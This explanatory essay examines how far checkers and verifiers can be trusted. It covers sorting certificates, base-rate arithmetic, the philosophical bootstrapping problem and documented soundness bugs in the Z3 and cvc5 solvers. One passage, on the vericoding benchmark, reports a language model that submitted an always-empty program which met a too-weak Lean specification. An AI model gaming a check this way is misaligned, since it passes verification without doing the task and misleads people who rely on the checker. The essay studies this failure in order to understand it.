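# Verifiers treated as oracles: the risk of trusting checking procedures whose reliability has not been proven

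## What a checker is and what it would take to trust one

A verifier, or checker, is a procedure that takes a candidate (a proof, a program, a neural network, an answer to a question) and accepts or rejects it against a stated requirement. Mathematicians use checkers on proofs that no referee could check in full, engineers use them on chip designs and compilers, and AI developers use them to grade the output of language models, often without anyone reading that output afterwards. Checkers are useful because checking a candidate is usually much easier than finding one. But most checkers are themselves programs, with bugs like any other, and people often treat an acceptance as conclusive even though nobody has shown that the checker accepts only what it should.

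In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines a colleague handing over computer files described as a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, far too long for anyone to read. Pollack suggests reading a simple program that checks the proof instead, since such a program can be much shorter than almost any interesting formal proof. Belief in the proof then depends on the checker, which helps only if somebody has good grounds for believing the checker.

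### Sorting, half checked

A toy example is a checker for a program that sorts lists of numbers. Given the input [3, 1, 2, 1], the program should return [1, 1, 2, 3]. The checker accepts the returned list if no number is smaller than the one before it, but its programmer forgot to check that all the input items are still there. The checker therefore accepts [1, 1, 2, 3], but also [1, 2, 3], [7] and the empty list.

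The slip seems to be common. Leichter (2014) quotes Phillip Hallam-Baker's recollection that only about half of the people who try to specify a sort remember this condition. The quote appears in *Is it mathematically provably impossible to construct a mechanism …*, a cryptography mailing list post about hidden back doors.

A specification is the formal statement of the requirement, and for sorting it has two parts. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) states it for Rocq, a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A function f is a sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l and is in increasing order. A permutation must contain the same items the same number of times. A test that only checked whether every number in one list occurs in the other would accept [1, 2, 3] even if the original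 list had two 1s.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a candidate that fails the requirement, and complete if it never rejects a candidate that meets it. Neither property is much use alone. A checker that rejects everything is trivially sound, as Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, and one that accepts everything is complete. The order-only checker is complete, since every correctly sorted list is in order. It is unsound for the two-part specification, but sound if the only requirement is that the output is in order. Because soundness depends on the specification as well as the checker, a claim that a checker is sound means little unless it names the specification.

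### Certificates and the trusted base

A repaired checker has to compare contents as well as order. Testing the order takes one pass through the list, but comparing the contents directly is, according to Namjoshi and Zuck, essentially as hard as sorting. Their way round this is to make the sorting program supply some of the evidence. Along with its output b it hands over a list π that gives, for each item of b, the position in the input a from which the item came. For the example, π is [2, 4, 3, 1]: the leading 1 came from position 2, the other 1 from position 4, and so on. The checker then tests four things:

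- b is in order;
- every entry of π is a real position in the input;
- each item b(i) equals a(π(i));
- no position occurs in π twice.

The last test is easy to overlook. Without it the output [1, 1, 1, 1] would pass, with π = [2, 2, 2, 2].

The list π is a certificate, which is a record of reasons that is produced with an answer and that a simpler program can check. If the certificate passes, this output is right, even if the sorting program is complicated and has bugs. If it fails, the user knows that something went wrong. Because the certificate depends only on the specification, one checker works for every sorting algorithm. Namjoshi and Zuck give a fourteen-line checker with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes the same arrangement for machine learning, where the AI system would produce a certificate with each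 result.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to mean what it should. For the sorting checker, it includes those fourteen lines, the compiler that translated them, the operating system and processor that ran them, and the specification. It does not include the sorting program, because the purpose of the checker is to make trusting that program unnecessary. Real projects sometimes publish a list of what they trust. *Granite* (2026), a method for proving that a processor leaks no more information than its specification allows, lists about 700 lines of specification, models of the memory and of the outside world, a program that prints circuits in a hardware language, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant, which performs the final check on a proof. The list omits the processor design because a machine-checked proof covers it.

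How small a trusted base seems depends partly on what a person already accepts. Namjoshi and Zuck give the example of a certificate that a graph cannot be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. The certificate shows one of two forbidden patterns in the graph, which will convince only people who already accept Kuratowski's theorem that those patterns are the only obstacles.

### Three claims in one sentence

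"The checker is correct" can mean that its method is sound on paper. For the repaired sorting checker, soundness is a small theorem: if b is in order and π matches b's items one to one with a's, then b is a sorted version of a.

It can also mean that the code carries out the method. A programmer could have the theorem right and still write a loop that stops one step early, so that the checker never compares the last two items and accepts a list ending in 3, 0. This is a soundness bug, a flaw in the code that lets the checker accept something it should reject. Namjoshi and Zuck note that the standard sorting algorithms all have correctness proofs but their implementations may still contain errors, because the programmer has to choose data structures, spell out steps and add optimisations that the proof does not cover.

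The sentence can also mean that the specification and the conditions of the run match what people care about. They might not match. The specification might mention only order, so the check passes even though a customer is missing half the records. The file might hold text, so alphabetical order puts "10" before "9". Another program might change the list after the check. Pollack separates "is it a theorem?", which a machine can answer, from "what theorem is it?", which no machine can answer because it requires comparing a formal statement with an informal idea in somebody's head. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), writing about security tools, likewise treats the adequacy of the specification, the faithfulness of the test environment and the correctness of the implementation as separate obligations.

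Where the order-only checker went wrong depends on the specification its programmer wrote. If the specification included both requirements, the method is unsound. If it included only the one about order, the method and code are both correct, and one could prove it, so the only fault is in the specification.

Something very close to this has happened with real software. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs together with proofs that the programs met them. One specification, in the proof assistant Lean, was meant to describe a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the output to be in order, and it required that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model submitted a program that always returns the empty list. With an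 empty output, both sides of that "exactly when" are false for every number, so the condition holds, and Lean correctly accepted the proof. Any ordered selection of the input's items without repeats would have met the specification, because it rules out duplicates and items not in the input but doesn't prevent the program from dropping items. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful outputs by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of their originals.

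Specifications can also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) includes the task of finding a number in a sorted array. One faulty specification requires the array to be strictly increasing, which excludes valid inputs with repeated values; another rejects the correct answer when the number is absent. Errors like these tend to be noticed because correct work fails the check, whereas a specification that is too weak causes no such failures.

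In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box whose answers are correct by definition. A real checker's verdict means that a particular version of the checker, on a particular machine, accepted a particular input against a particular specification. People treat a verifier as an oracle when they replace "the checker accepted it" with "it is true" and drop the version, the machine and the specification. The term therefore describes how someone uses a checker, so one person may treat it as an oracle while a colleague treats the same verdict as evidence. This shortcut is usually harmless, and nobody could work without it. It causes problems when people pass on the shortened claim, because those who hear only "it is true" can't tell which conditions to re-examine.

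### What an acceptance is worth

Even for someone who keeps the conditions in view, the value of an acceptance depends on more than the checker. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of bad candidates that the checker accepts, and let p be the share of good candidates among all those submitted. A complete checker accepts all the good candidates, which are p of the total, and a fraction f of the bad ones, which adds (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted candidate is good is therefore

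p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the checker accepts 1% of bad candidates (f = 1%). If half the candidates are good, the formula gives 0.5 / 0.505, so about 99% of the accepted candidates are good. If only one in a thousand is good, the same checker gives about 9%. Among 100,000 candidates, it would accept all 100 good ones and 999 of the 99,900 bad ones. *NOVA* (2026) makes this point about using AI to search for new knowledge. As the search goes on, undiscovered valid results become rarer, until even a small false acceptance rate can fill the accepted set with invalid ones.

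If a checker is incomplete and accepts only a share v of the good candidates, pv replaces p in both places where p stands alone, which lowers the result somewhat. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which 1% of candidates are good, v = 90% and f = 1%, and finds that about 48% of accepted candidates are good. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same calculation in odds, where one acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by v/f. With a complete checker and f = 1%, the multiplier is 100, so even odds become 100 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 100 to 999. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that drawing fresh candidates from the same source until one passes does not raise the probability that the accepted candidate is good.

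The value of f usually depends on the candidates as well as the checker. For the order-only checker, f is 0 if the sorting program's only fault is to leave items out of place, but 1 if the program orders everything correctly and drops items. In the second case the formula returns p, so the user learns nothing from the acceptance. A rate measured on one population of bad candidates may therefore be worthless on another, and it is most suspect when whoever produces the candidates is trying to get past the checker.

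Some checkers have a proven error bound that covers every bad candidate. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a way to compare the contents of two lists without a certificate. The method evaluates the polynomials P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) and Q(x) = (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N) at random points. If the lists hold the same items, P and Q agree everywhere. Otherwise, P − Q is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most N − 1, so P and Q agree at no more than N − 1 points. For lists of 1,000 numbers and a point drawn at random from a billion, a single comparison in exact arithmetic has less than a one-in-a-million chance of error, whichever wrong list the sorting program returned. A sound checker has f = 0, so the formula gives 1 however rare good candidates are.

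### Grounds for trusting a checker

A proof of soundness can show that the checker accepts no bad candidate, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A checker with a machine-checked proof of soundness is called a verified checker, and Namjoshi and Zuck's fourteen-line checker is an example. The proof may cover only the checking method, or the code as well. It cannot show that the specification is the right one, and its assumptions can be substantial. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes what can still cause a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof to produce wrong code, starting with the formal models of the source and target languages.

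If separately written checkers accept the same candidate, their agreement can show that the acceptance doesn't depend on a fault in only one of them. If two checkers each have f = 1% and their errors are unrelated, they will both accept about 1 in 10,000 bad candidates. If they share a blind spot, they may both still accept 1 in 100. For example, if three programmers all forget to check for lost items, their checkers will all accept output with items missing. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language models for economic theory, acknowledges that a flawed lemma would go undetected if the model that proposes a result and the model that attacks it both shared it.

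How much protection repeated checking gives also depends on what changes between runs. Pollack finds it incredible that independent computing platforms would wrongly agree about a proof, but running the same checker on several platforms doesn't remove bugs in the checker. Calling one fallible verifier several times gives even less protection. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats repeated calls on the same candidate as dependent. In its model, if the verifier accepts a wrong answer on more than half of its calls, adding calls makes that answer more likely to win a majority vote.

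Testing a checker on known bad candidates can show how often it accepts the kinds the testers thought of. Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs, never their absence, applies to checkers too, but tests can still put an upper bound on f, the fraction of bad candidates accepted, for a given population. If a checker rejects all of n bad candidates drawn at random from that population, f is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 rejections with no false accepts support f < 1%. When only one candidate in a thousand is good, being 99% sure of an accepted candidate requires f to be about 1 in 100,000, which takes some 300,000 rejections with no false accepts. The order-only checker would pass even that test if the testers made their bad lists by shuffling good ones, because the test would include no ordered lists with the wrong items.

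A track record can show that people have used the checker for a long time without noticing an error. Pollack gives such a record real weight for compilers and operating systems, because their many users also test them and a consensus develops. But a wrong acceptance enters the record only if someone learns from other evidence that the candidate was bad. If the checker's own verdicts are the only evidence about past candidates, the record will show no errors, however bad the checker is.

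## The fuel gauge problem: can a checker's own record show that it is reliable?

Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) gives the standard philosophical example of a track record built entirely from a source's own verdicts. Roxanne drives a car with a fuel gauge. The gauge is accurate, but she has no reason to think it either accurate or inaccurate. Every day she reads it, believes that the tank holds what the needle shows, and notes that the gauge was right again, without checking the tank any other way. After some weeks she has a long list of correct readings and no incorrect ones, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

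Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning in steps. On a day when the needle points to F, she believes:

1. The gauge reads "F".
2. The tank is full.
3. The reading matches the contents of the tank.

On other days the needle points elsewhere, but she always ends by believing that it matches. After many days she adds:

4. I have read the gauge many times, and it matched the tank every time.
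5. The gauge always matches the tank.
6. The gauge is reliable.

Vogel's target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The version in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* adds that the person must have no defeaters, meaning reasons to distrust the belief. Roxanne seems to satisfy this theory at each step. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the needle points to F. The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. She deduces that the reading matches the tank and counts the matches. After a long unbroken run, she infers that the gauge is reliable. This is ordinary induction, like concluding that a bus usually runs late because it has been late on many mornings.

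Yet she has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable. If the needle had pointed a quarter of a tank too high every day, she would still have believed it and listed just as many readings as correct. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping.

The problem does not depend on induction, as a version from Titelbaum shows. Suppose Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading is then enough. From the premises that the needle points to F and that the tank is full, she can infer that the gauge was right today, and therefore that it is always right. This version needs only closure, the principle that someone who is justified in believing certain premises is also justified in believing whatever they jointly entail.

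### Easy knowledge

Few philosophers hold reliabilism in the simple form that Vogel attacked, but Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. In one of Cohen's examples, a father is buying a red table for his son, who worries that the table in the shop may be white and lit by red lights. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. Each step seems fine, but the argument gives the son no reason to stop worrying.

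*Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) gives a version closer to the fuel gauge case. A man with no idea whether his colour vision works has someone hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he believes that it is red and infers that his vision worked that time. After enough cards, he concludes that his colour vision is reliable. Theories other than reliabilism could also license each step, such as one holding only that something's looking red is a good reason to believe that it is red, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

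Cohen traces the difficulty to two claims that each sound right. First, nobody can have justified beliefs from perception without already being justified in believing that perception is reliable. Second, nobody can be justified in believing that perception is reliable without already having justified beliefs from perception, since its reliability is a fact about the world that people have to find out. If both are true, nobody has any justified perceptual beliefs. Rejecting the first claim allows the reasoning in the coloured cards example, while rejecting the second means that people can know their own eyes are reliable without investigating them.

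### Alston's defence of circular support

William Alston had examined arguments of this kind before Vogel's gauge example appeared. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and somebody wants to count this as a success for sense perception. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, points out that the obvious way to check the belief is to look. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Every entry in perception's track record therefore relies on perception.

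An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is among its premises. The track-record argument for perception is not logically circular, since its premises are about goldfinches and trees, not reliability. Its possible fault is that anyone who accepts those premises is already trusting perception in practice, which Alston calls epistemic circularity. He calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from the source itself, and thinks that perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic.

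Alston concludes that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that a belief based on how things look is justified as long as there are no overriding reasons against it. A person can then be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch or a tree without first being justified in believing that perception is reliable. The premises are justified, the induction from them is legitimate, and the conclusion gains support it did not have before. Someone who notices that the argument is circular may lose confidence in it, but on Alston's view it still supports its conclusion.

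He does see two things the argument cannot do. It cannot rationally persuade a person who really doubts perception, because that person will not grant the premises. Nor can it provide what he calls full reflective justification, in which a person shows that every premise is justified, then does the same for every premise used in showing that, and so on. Somewhere along the way the reliability of perception has to come in as an explicit premise, and the argument becomes logically circular. Alston concludes that no belief whatever can have full reflective justification. (The limits on what a formal system can prove about its own soundness are a separate, mathematical matter.)

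Alston's defence seems to prove too much when applied to Roxanne. Perception may be basic, but a fuel gauge is not, because she can check it with a dipstick. His argument applies whether or not another check is available, so it gives no reason to limit his leniency to sources that can't be checked in any other way. It assumes only that a person may believe a source without prior evidence about it, and simple reliabilism allows this for gauges as readily as for eyes.

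A defender can accept this. Reliabilism is a form of externalism, the view that what justifies a belief may be a fact to which the believer has no access, such as the state of the wiring behind the dashboard. James Van Cleve, another defender of circular support, argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will end in scepticism. If he is right, Roxanne's easy justification is simply the price of anybody knowing anything. (Wright (2008) urges caution about the common idea that externalism can defuse scepticism in the first place.)

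This seems hard to accept. Cohen objects that the man with the cards knows before he starts that he will judge his vision correct every time, because he will infer the real colour from the apparent one, so the test cannot confirm anything. And even if Roxanne ends up with justification in the externalist's sense, it is useless for what people usually want from a track record. A passenger who asks whether the gauge works already doubts its readings, so a list made from those readings does not answer the question.

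### Demanding reliability first

The most natural reply is that Roxanne may not believe the gauge until she has some reason to think it reliable. For gauges this is sensible advice and easy to follow, since she can borrow a dipstick. But someone could demand the same of the dipstick, and then of her eyesight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes the circle that results, in which people seem unable to say what they know until they can tell when they know something, and unable to tell when they know something until they can say what they know.

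Alston adds that the demand is arbitrary wherever it stops. If looking at a tree can justify the belief that it is there only together with a justified belief that looking is reliable, then by the same reasoning that pair needs a justified belief that such pairs are reliable, and so on without end. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that the requirement over-intellectualises knowledge.

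Jonathan Weisberg has argued that the demand does not even stop bootstrapping. Suppose Roxanne has tested the gauge and knows that it is right 95% of the time. She may then believe its readings, so she can make her list again, find no errors on it, and conclude that the gauge is more than 95% reliable. Cohen thinks this version fails because, although Roxanne may be entitled to each entry, she is not entitled to the claim that the whole list is free of errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten readings are all correct is about 60%, and for fifty readings it is under 8%.

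Weisberg also gives a smaller case that avoids long lists. Starla knows that a newspaper is reliable, reads its first sentence, believes it, and becomes very slightly more confident that the next sentence will be true. Even this tiny gain seems wrong. Cohen agrees, because Starla already expected the first sentence to be true before she knew what it said. Reading it told her what it said but gave her no new evidence that it was true. Likewise, the 95% for a tested gauge came from the tests, and later readings don't change it.

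### Support nobody had to earn

Crispin Wright's theory of entitlement (2004) requires reasons for trusting a source but exempts a few fundamental ones. On this view, as Titelbaum describes it, people may accept that perception is reliable without any evidence. A fuel gauge is not exempt, so Roxanne needs evidence that it is reliable before she can rely on it. This gives the intuitively right verdict on her case and stops the regress, because the chain of checks ends at a source that needs no check. It also means that no track record ever establishes that perception is reliable, since people were entitled to accept this from the beginning.

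The theory does not settle how far the exemptions extend. Perception has a good claim to one, since nobody can do without it. Most instruments are not indispensable in this way, however familiar they are, and people can easily mistake long habit for an entitlement. An entitlement allows a person to go ahead without a check, but it is not evidence and does not change the chance of error.

Cohen's own answer, from 2010, is close to Wright's, but he argues for it differently. Suppose a good rule lets a person infer "this is red" from "this looks red". Before looking at any card, the man can suppose that the next one looks red, apply the rule, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. He can do the same for every other colour. So he is already justified, to whatever degree the rule allows, in expecting apparent and real colours to match. When he then looks at the cards, he learns their colours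 but gains no further justification for believing that his vision works. Cohen admits that this seems like pulling a rabbit out of a hat, because it gives people a reason to believe something about the world before they have looked at it. He argues that anyone who accepts such rules of inference must also accept that consequence.

The same reasoning applies to the gauge if Roxanne follows a rule of this kind when she infers the fuel level from the needle. If the rule is good, she could have worked out before turning on the ignition that the reading would match the tank. If it is not, she was never justified in believing any of the readings. Weeks of readings do not improve her position in either case. Cohen notes that the argument does not help standard reliabilists, who hold that justification comes from the reliability of the process and need not involve any rule that a person could try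 out in advance.

### Rules against self-supporting arguments

Several philosophers have tried to let Roxanne keep her beliefs about the tank while blocking only her conclusion about the gauge. Vogel proposed that nobody can use a rule to justify the belief that the same rule is reliable. Cohen replies that such a ban covers more than Vogel wanted, because it applies to every belief that supports the conclusion, including the belief that the tank is full. To leave that belief alone, the ban has to allow someone to use a rule to establish the rule's perfect record, but forbid the small further step of concluding that the rule is reliable.

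Weisberg's no-feedback principle instead concerns where a conclusion's support comes from. Suppose a person reasons from some premises to an intermediate conclusion, and from there to a final one. If the premises alone do not support the final conclusion, the principle blocks the last step. Roxanne starts with a list of gauge readings: full on Monday, half on Tuesday, three quarters on Wednesday. The list alone is no evidence that the gauge is accurate, and her beliefs about the tank came from the same list, so they can't add the missing support.

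This seems to me the right description of her mistake.

Taken as a general rule, though, the principle conflicts with closure. It lets Roxanne believe that the gauge reads "F" and that the tank is full, but not that the reading matches the tank, which follows trivially. Restricting the principle to inductive arguments avoids this, but then it no longer covers the gauge that is either always right or always wrong. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) think that Weisberg rejects too much, and that more modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism.

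Titelbaum's test concerns what a person can know before she starts. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" if three things hold at the outset:

- she is not yet justified in believing the claim;
- she knows that at a particular later time she will not be justified in believing that it is false;
- she knows that if it is true, she will by then be justified in believing it.

He argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow investigations like this, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. In his example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is not. The jester obeys, and all his stories happen to be true. It would be absurd if the stories justified the king in believing the rumour,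 since he would have heard such stories either way. Roxanne is in the king's position if she knows that reliabilism is true and can foresee how she will reason.

Vogel had considered an objection along these lines and doubted it. He pointed out that the process by which people know they are conscious is surely reliable, yet it could never yield the result that they are not. Titelbaum answers that anyone able to investigate whether she is conscious already has justification for believing that she is, so the case is not a no-lose investigation. The fixed later time also matters. Someone who tests the positive integers one by one for a certain property may find an example but can never finish ruling one out. Her search is still respectable, because she does not know of any particular date by which an existing example would have turned up.

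Titelbaum argues that philosophers who want to avoid no-lose investigations without accepting scepticism must give up either closure or externalism. Without closure, Roxanne could be justified in believing that the tank is full when the only possibilities under consideration are ones where the needle matches the tank, yet not be justified once she asks whether the two might disagree. Without externalism, she could notice when she lacked justification, and that would count against the gauge. Simple reliabilists keep both principles, so they cannot rule out her no-lose investigation.

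### What a dipstick adds

People can agree about what is wrong with Roxanne's list without settling any of this. The odds calculation for accepted candidates works for the gauge too. Roxanne will record a match every day whether or not the gauge is reliable, so each match multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 1, and ten thousand matches leave them where they began. (Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues more broadly that Bayesian tools, of which this is the simplest, can solve some of reliabilism's most pressing problems.)

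Now suppose she checks the gauge with a dipstick. The gauge has five marks, and a broken one would point to any of them at random. A working gauge always agrees with the dipstick, while a broken one agrees one time in five, so each match multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 5. Three matches multiply them by 125, which turns odds of 1 to 10 into 12.5 to 1. The matches are evidence because the gauge could have failed the test, and a single clear mismatch would have shown that it was broken.

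Having a dipstick does not guarantee that Roxanne can detect a faulty gauge. If the likely fault is a needle stuck at F, and she uses the dipstick only after filling up, a broken gauge will pass every time. It will also pass every time if somebody marked the dipstick by copying the gauge. Titelbaum complains that writers on bootstrapping say very little about what makes a check "independent". For this purpose, a workable answer is that the check must be likely to give a different reading from the gauge when the gauge is wrong. It need not be independent in every respect. Roxanne reads both instruments with the same eyes, but poor eyesight would not normally make a faulty gauge and a sound dipstick agree.

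A source's own output can also sometimes show that it is unreliable. If Roxanne drives all day without refuelling and the needle rises, she has good reason to distrust the gauge, whereas a steady fall gives her a little reason to trust it. Titelbaum rules out this kind of evidence by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or add fuel each day, so that no pattern of readings would look suspicious. Cohen grants that stable colours are some evidence for colour vision, but not much, because a systematic fault, such as red things always looking green, would leave them just as stable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a critical use of this method on witnesses. Rich testimony can help in judging the witness who gave it, because a long and detailed story gives a liar many chances to contradict himself.

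### Detectors for something nobody has seen

Scientists sometimes have no independent way to check an instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985), using the physicist Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves. Weber reported from 1969 onwards that his detectors, large aluminium bars, were picking up these ripples in spacetime. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing. Physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell which detectors were good, but they needed a good detector to find out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, so scientists settled the matter partly by social means.

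Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists can escape the regress through calibration. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and looked for them in the output. A detector that misses such pulses has failed, whatever the truth about gravitational waves. The critics' method of analysis found the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might not resemble the pulses, and that his method might be better at detecting real waves. Collins likewise stressed that calibration assumes that the substitute signal resembles the real one, which is a serious limitation when nobody has yet observed the real one.

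Franklin's case therefore rests on more than the pulses. The critics also ran Weber's method on their own data and still found no waves. Weber's method had found simultaneous signals in recordings from his detector and another group's, but because of a time-zone error he had compared recordings made some four hours apart, which could not have contained any.

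## SAT and SMT solvers: checking the answer instead of trusting the solver

Weber and his critics had no direct way to check what a detector reported, but people who use logic solvers can often check the solver's answer. Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer, and users can sometimes get a certificate for an "unsatisfiable" one.

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives such as (a ∨ ¬b), meaning "a or not b". At least one alternative in every clause has to hold. Given the clauses (a ∨ b), (a ∨ ¬b) and (¬a ∨ b), a solver reports "satisfiable" and prints an assignment in which a and b are both true. Anyone can substitute these values and see that each clause holds.

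Adding the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b) rules out that assignment, and the right answer becomes "unsatisfiable". There is no longer an assignment to substitute into the formula, and unless the user has asked for more, the solver returns only that one word. With two variables, a person can check the answer by trying all four assignments, but 300 variables have more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe.

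An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handles numbers, text, arrays and other kinds of data. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, show how one works on the formula

x < 0 and y < 0 and (x + y > 0 or x·y < 0).

Its core is a SAT solver that treats the four comparisons as plain true-or-false variables. It has to make the first two true, and it first tries making x + y > 0 true too. A separate arithmetic component reports a conflict, because two negative numbers cannot have a positive sum. The core goes back and tries x·y < 0, which the arithmetic component also rejects. No options remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Real solvers add many refinements to this. Z3, Microsoft's solver, had 657 command-line parameters in 2025.

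Many program verifiers, including Dafny and Verus, leave most of their proof work to an SMT solver. They send it a formula describing a way for the program to go wrong. A result of "satisfiable" means there is a bug, and the satisfying assignment shows how to trigger it. The program passes when the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which is the harder result to check. A wrong "unsatisfiable" can certify a faulty program.

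### Wrong answers from trusted solvers

In 2020, people had good reasons to trust Z3 and its main rival, CVC4. *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) notes that both had been in development for over ten years, had extensive test suites, and rarely turned out to have soundness bugs, the paper's term for wrong answers, whether "sat" or "unsat". Almost all the critical bugs on record had surfaced in the applications that relied on the solvers.

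To search for more faults, testers needed formulas hard enough to expose them, with correct answers that were already known. Many earlier tools generated formulas whose answers were unknown, so they could detect only crashes and disagreements between solvers.

Semantic fusion starts from two formulas with known answers. Take x > 0 ∧ x > 1 and y < 0 ∧ y < 1, which are both satisfiable. Join them, introduce a new variable z to stand for x + y, and replace some occurrences of x by z − y and some of y by z − x. One result is

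x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1 ∧ z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1.

Solutions to the original formulas also satisfy the combined formula when z = x + y, for example x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1. The solver now has to reason about both parts together, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" is wrong. A similar method combines two unsatisfiable formulas into a new unsatisfiable one. In four months, Winterer and colleagues found 45 confirmed bugs, including 29 soundness bugs (24 in Z3 and 5 in CVC4).

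Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, looked only for wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. Their tool, STORM, takes an existing formula and chooses values for its variables. It breaks the formula into pieces, works out which pieces are true under those values, and recombines them at random, negating any combination that comes out false. The chosen values satisfy the new formula, so "satisfiable" is again the only right answer. STORM found 29 bugs of this kind in three of the seven solvers tested, and the developers confirmed all of them. One of the formulas, after simplification, was

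¬B ∧ ¬(¬A ∧ B) ∧ A.

When Z3 used one of its simplification procedures, it returned "unsatisfiable" for a formula that is true when A is true and B is false. The equivalent formula ¬B ∧ A did not trigger the bug.

The testers were looking for unusual formulas, so these counts do not give a false acceptance rate for everyday work. Some of the faults were also new. A recent change to the code had introduced the one that a fused formula exposed in CVC4. But a Z3 developer who saw the original 194-line version of STORM's formula thought a tool from his own PhD had generated it, so such formulas are not wholly artificial. Another fault that STORM found, in a component of Z3 that handles text, had been there for a long time even though testers had run two specialised tools on that component.

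The testsmt project, which developed semantic fusion, lists 386 soundness bugs in Z3 and 77 in CVC4 and its successor cvc5. Developers have fixed 324 of the 463. *Once4All* (2025) describes a newer effort to find bugs in Z3 and cvc5, in which language models write the programs that generate the test formulas.

### A misplaced check in cvc5

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they know secret values meeting some condition without revealing the values. Blockchains use such proofs for private payments, and some identity systems use them to protect personal data. A programmer writes the condition as a program, which a compiler turns into polynomial equations over a finite field. The field here is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime p. The proof shows only that the secret values satisfy these equations.

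*Formally Verifying Noir Zero Knowledge Programs with NAVe* (Antonino and Jain, 2026) gives an example in which the program needs the inverse of x, the number y for which x·y = 1. Putting the whole calculation into equations takes 379 constraints, but only 2 are needed if the prover calculates y by any means and the program enforces only the check that x·y = 1. If the programmer forgets the check, a dishonest prover can supply any y. According to a survey cited in *Split Gröbner Bases for Satisfiability Modulo Finite Fields* (Ozdemir, Pailoor and colleagues, 2024), missing constraints account for 95% of the vulnerabilities at this level.

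NAVe is a verifier meant to catch such omissions. It uses cvc5 to check whether any values satisfy the program's equations but violate the condition the programmer intended. If cvc5 returns "unsatisfiable", the program passes.

While testing NAVe, its developers at the Oxford company TBTL noticed that cvc5 had answered "unsatisfiable" for a formula that had solutions. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how they reduced the formula to a single equation:

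2w₀ + w₁ = 4.

One solution is w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 4. The fault was in a component that handles sums of the form b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + …, which are common because programs often break numbers into bits. If such a sum has n terms and every b is 0 or 1, it can be at most 2ⁿ − 1, so an equation that sets it to 2ⁿ or more has no solution. The component treated 2w₀ + w₁ as a sum of this kind with n = 2 and reported a contradiction because 4 is at least 2². But the formula didn't require w₀ or w₁ to be 0 or 1. The code did test for this requirement, but only a few lines later and for another purpose. TBTL's fix, which became part of cvc5 on 27 February 2026, moved six lines so that the test came first.

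Ozdemir and colleagues had proved that their procedure gives correct answers as long as its extra deduction rules are sound. Their rule for these sums applies only when every term is known to be 0 or 1, but the code left out that condition. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal the error, because the solver reported 881 of the 969 test formulas it settled as unsatisfiable, and a solver that reports this result too readily is still correct when the formula really is unsatisfiable.

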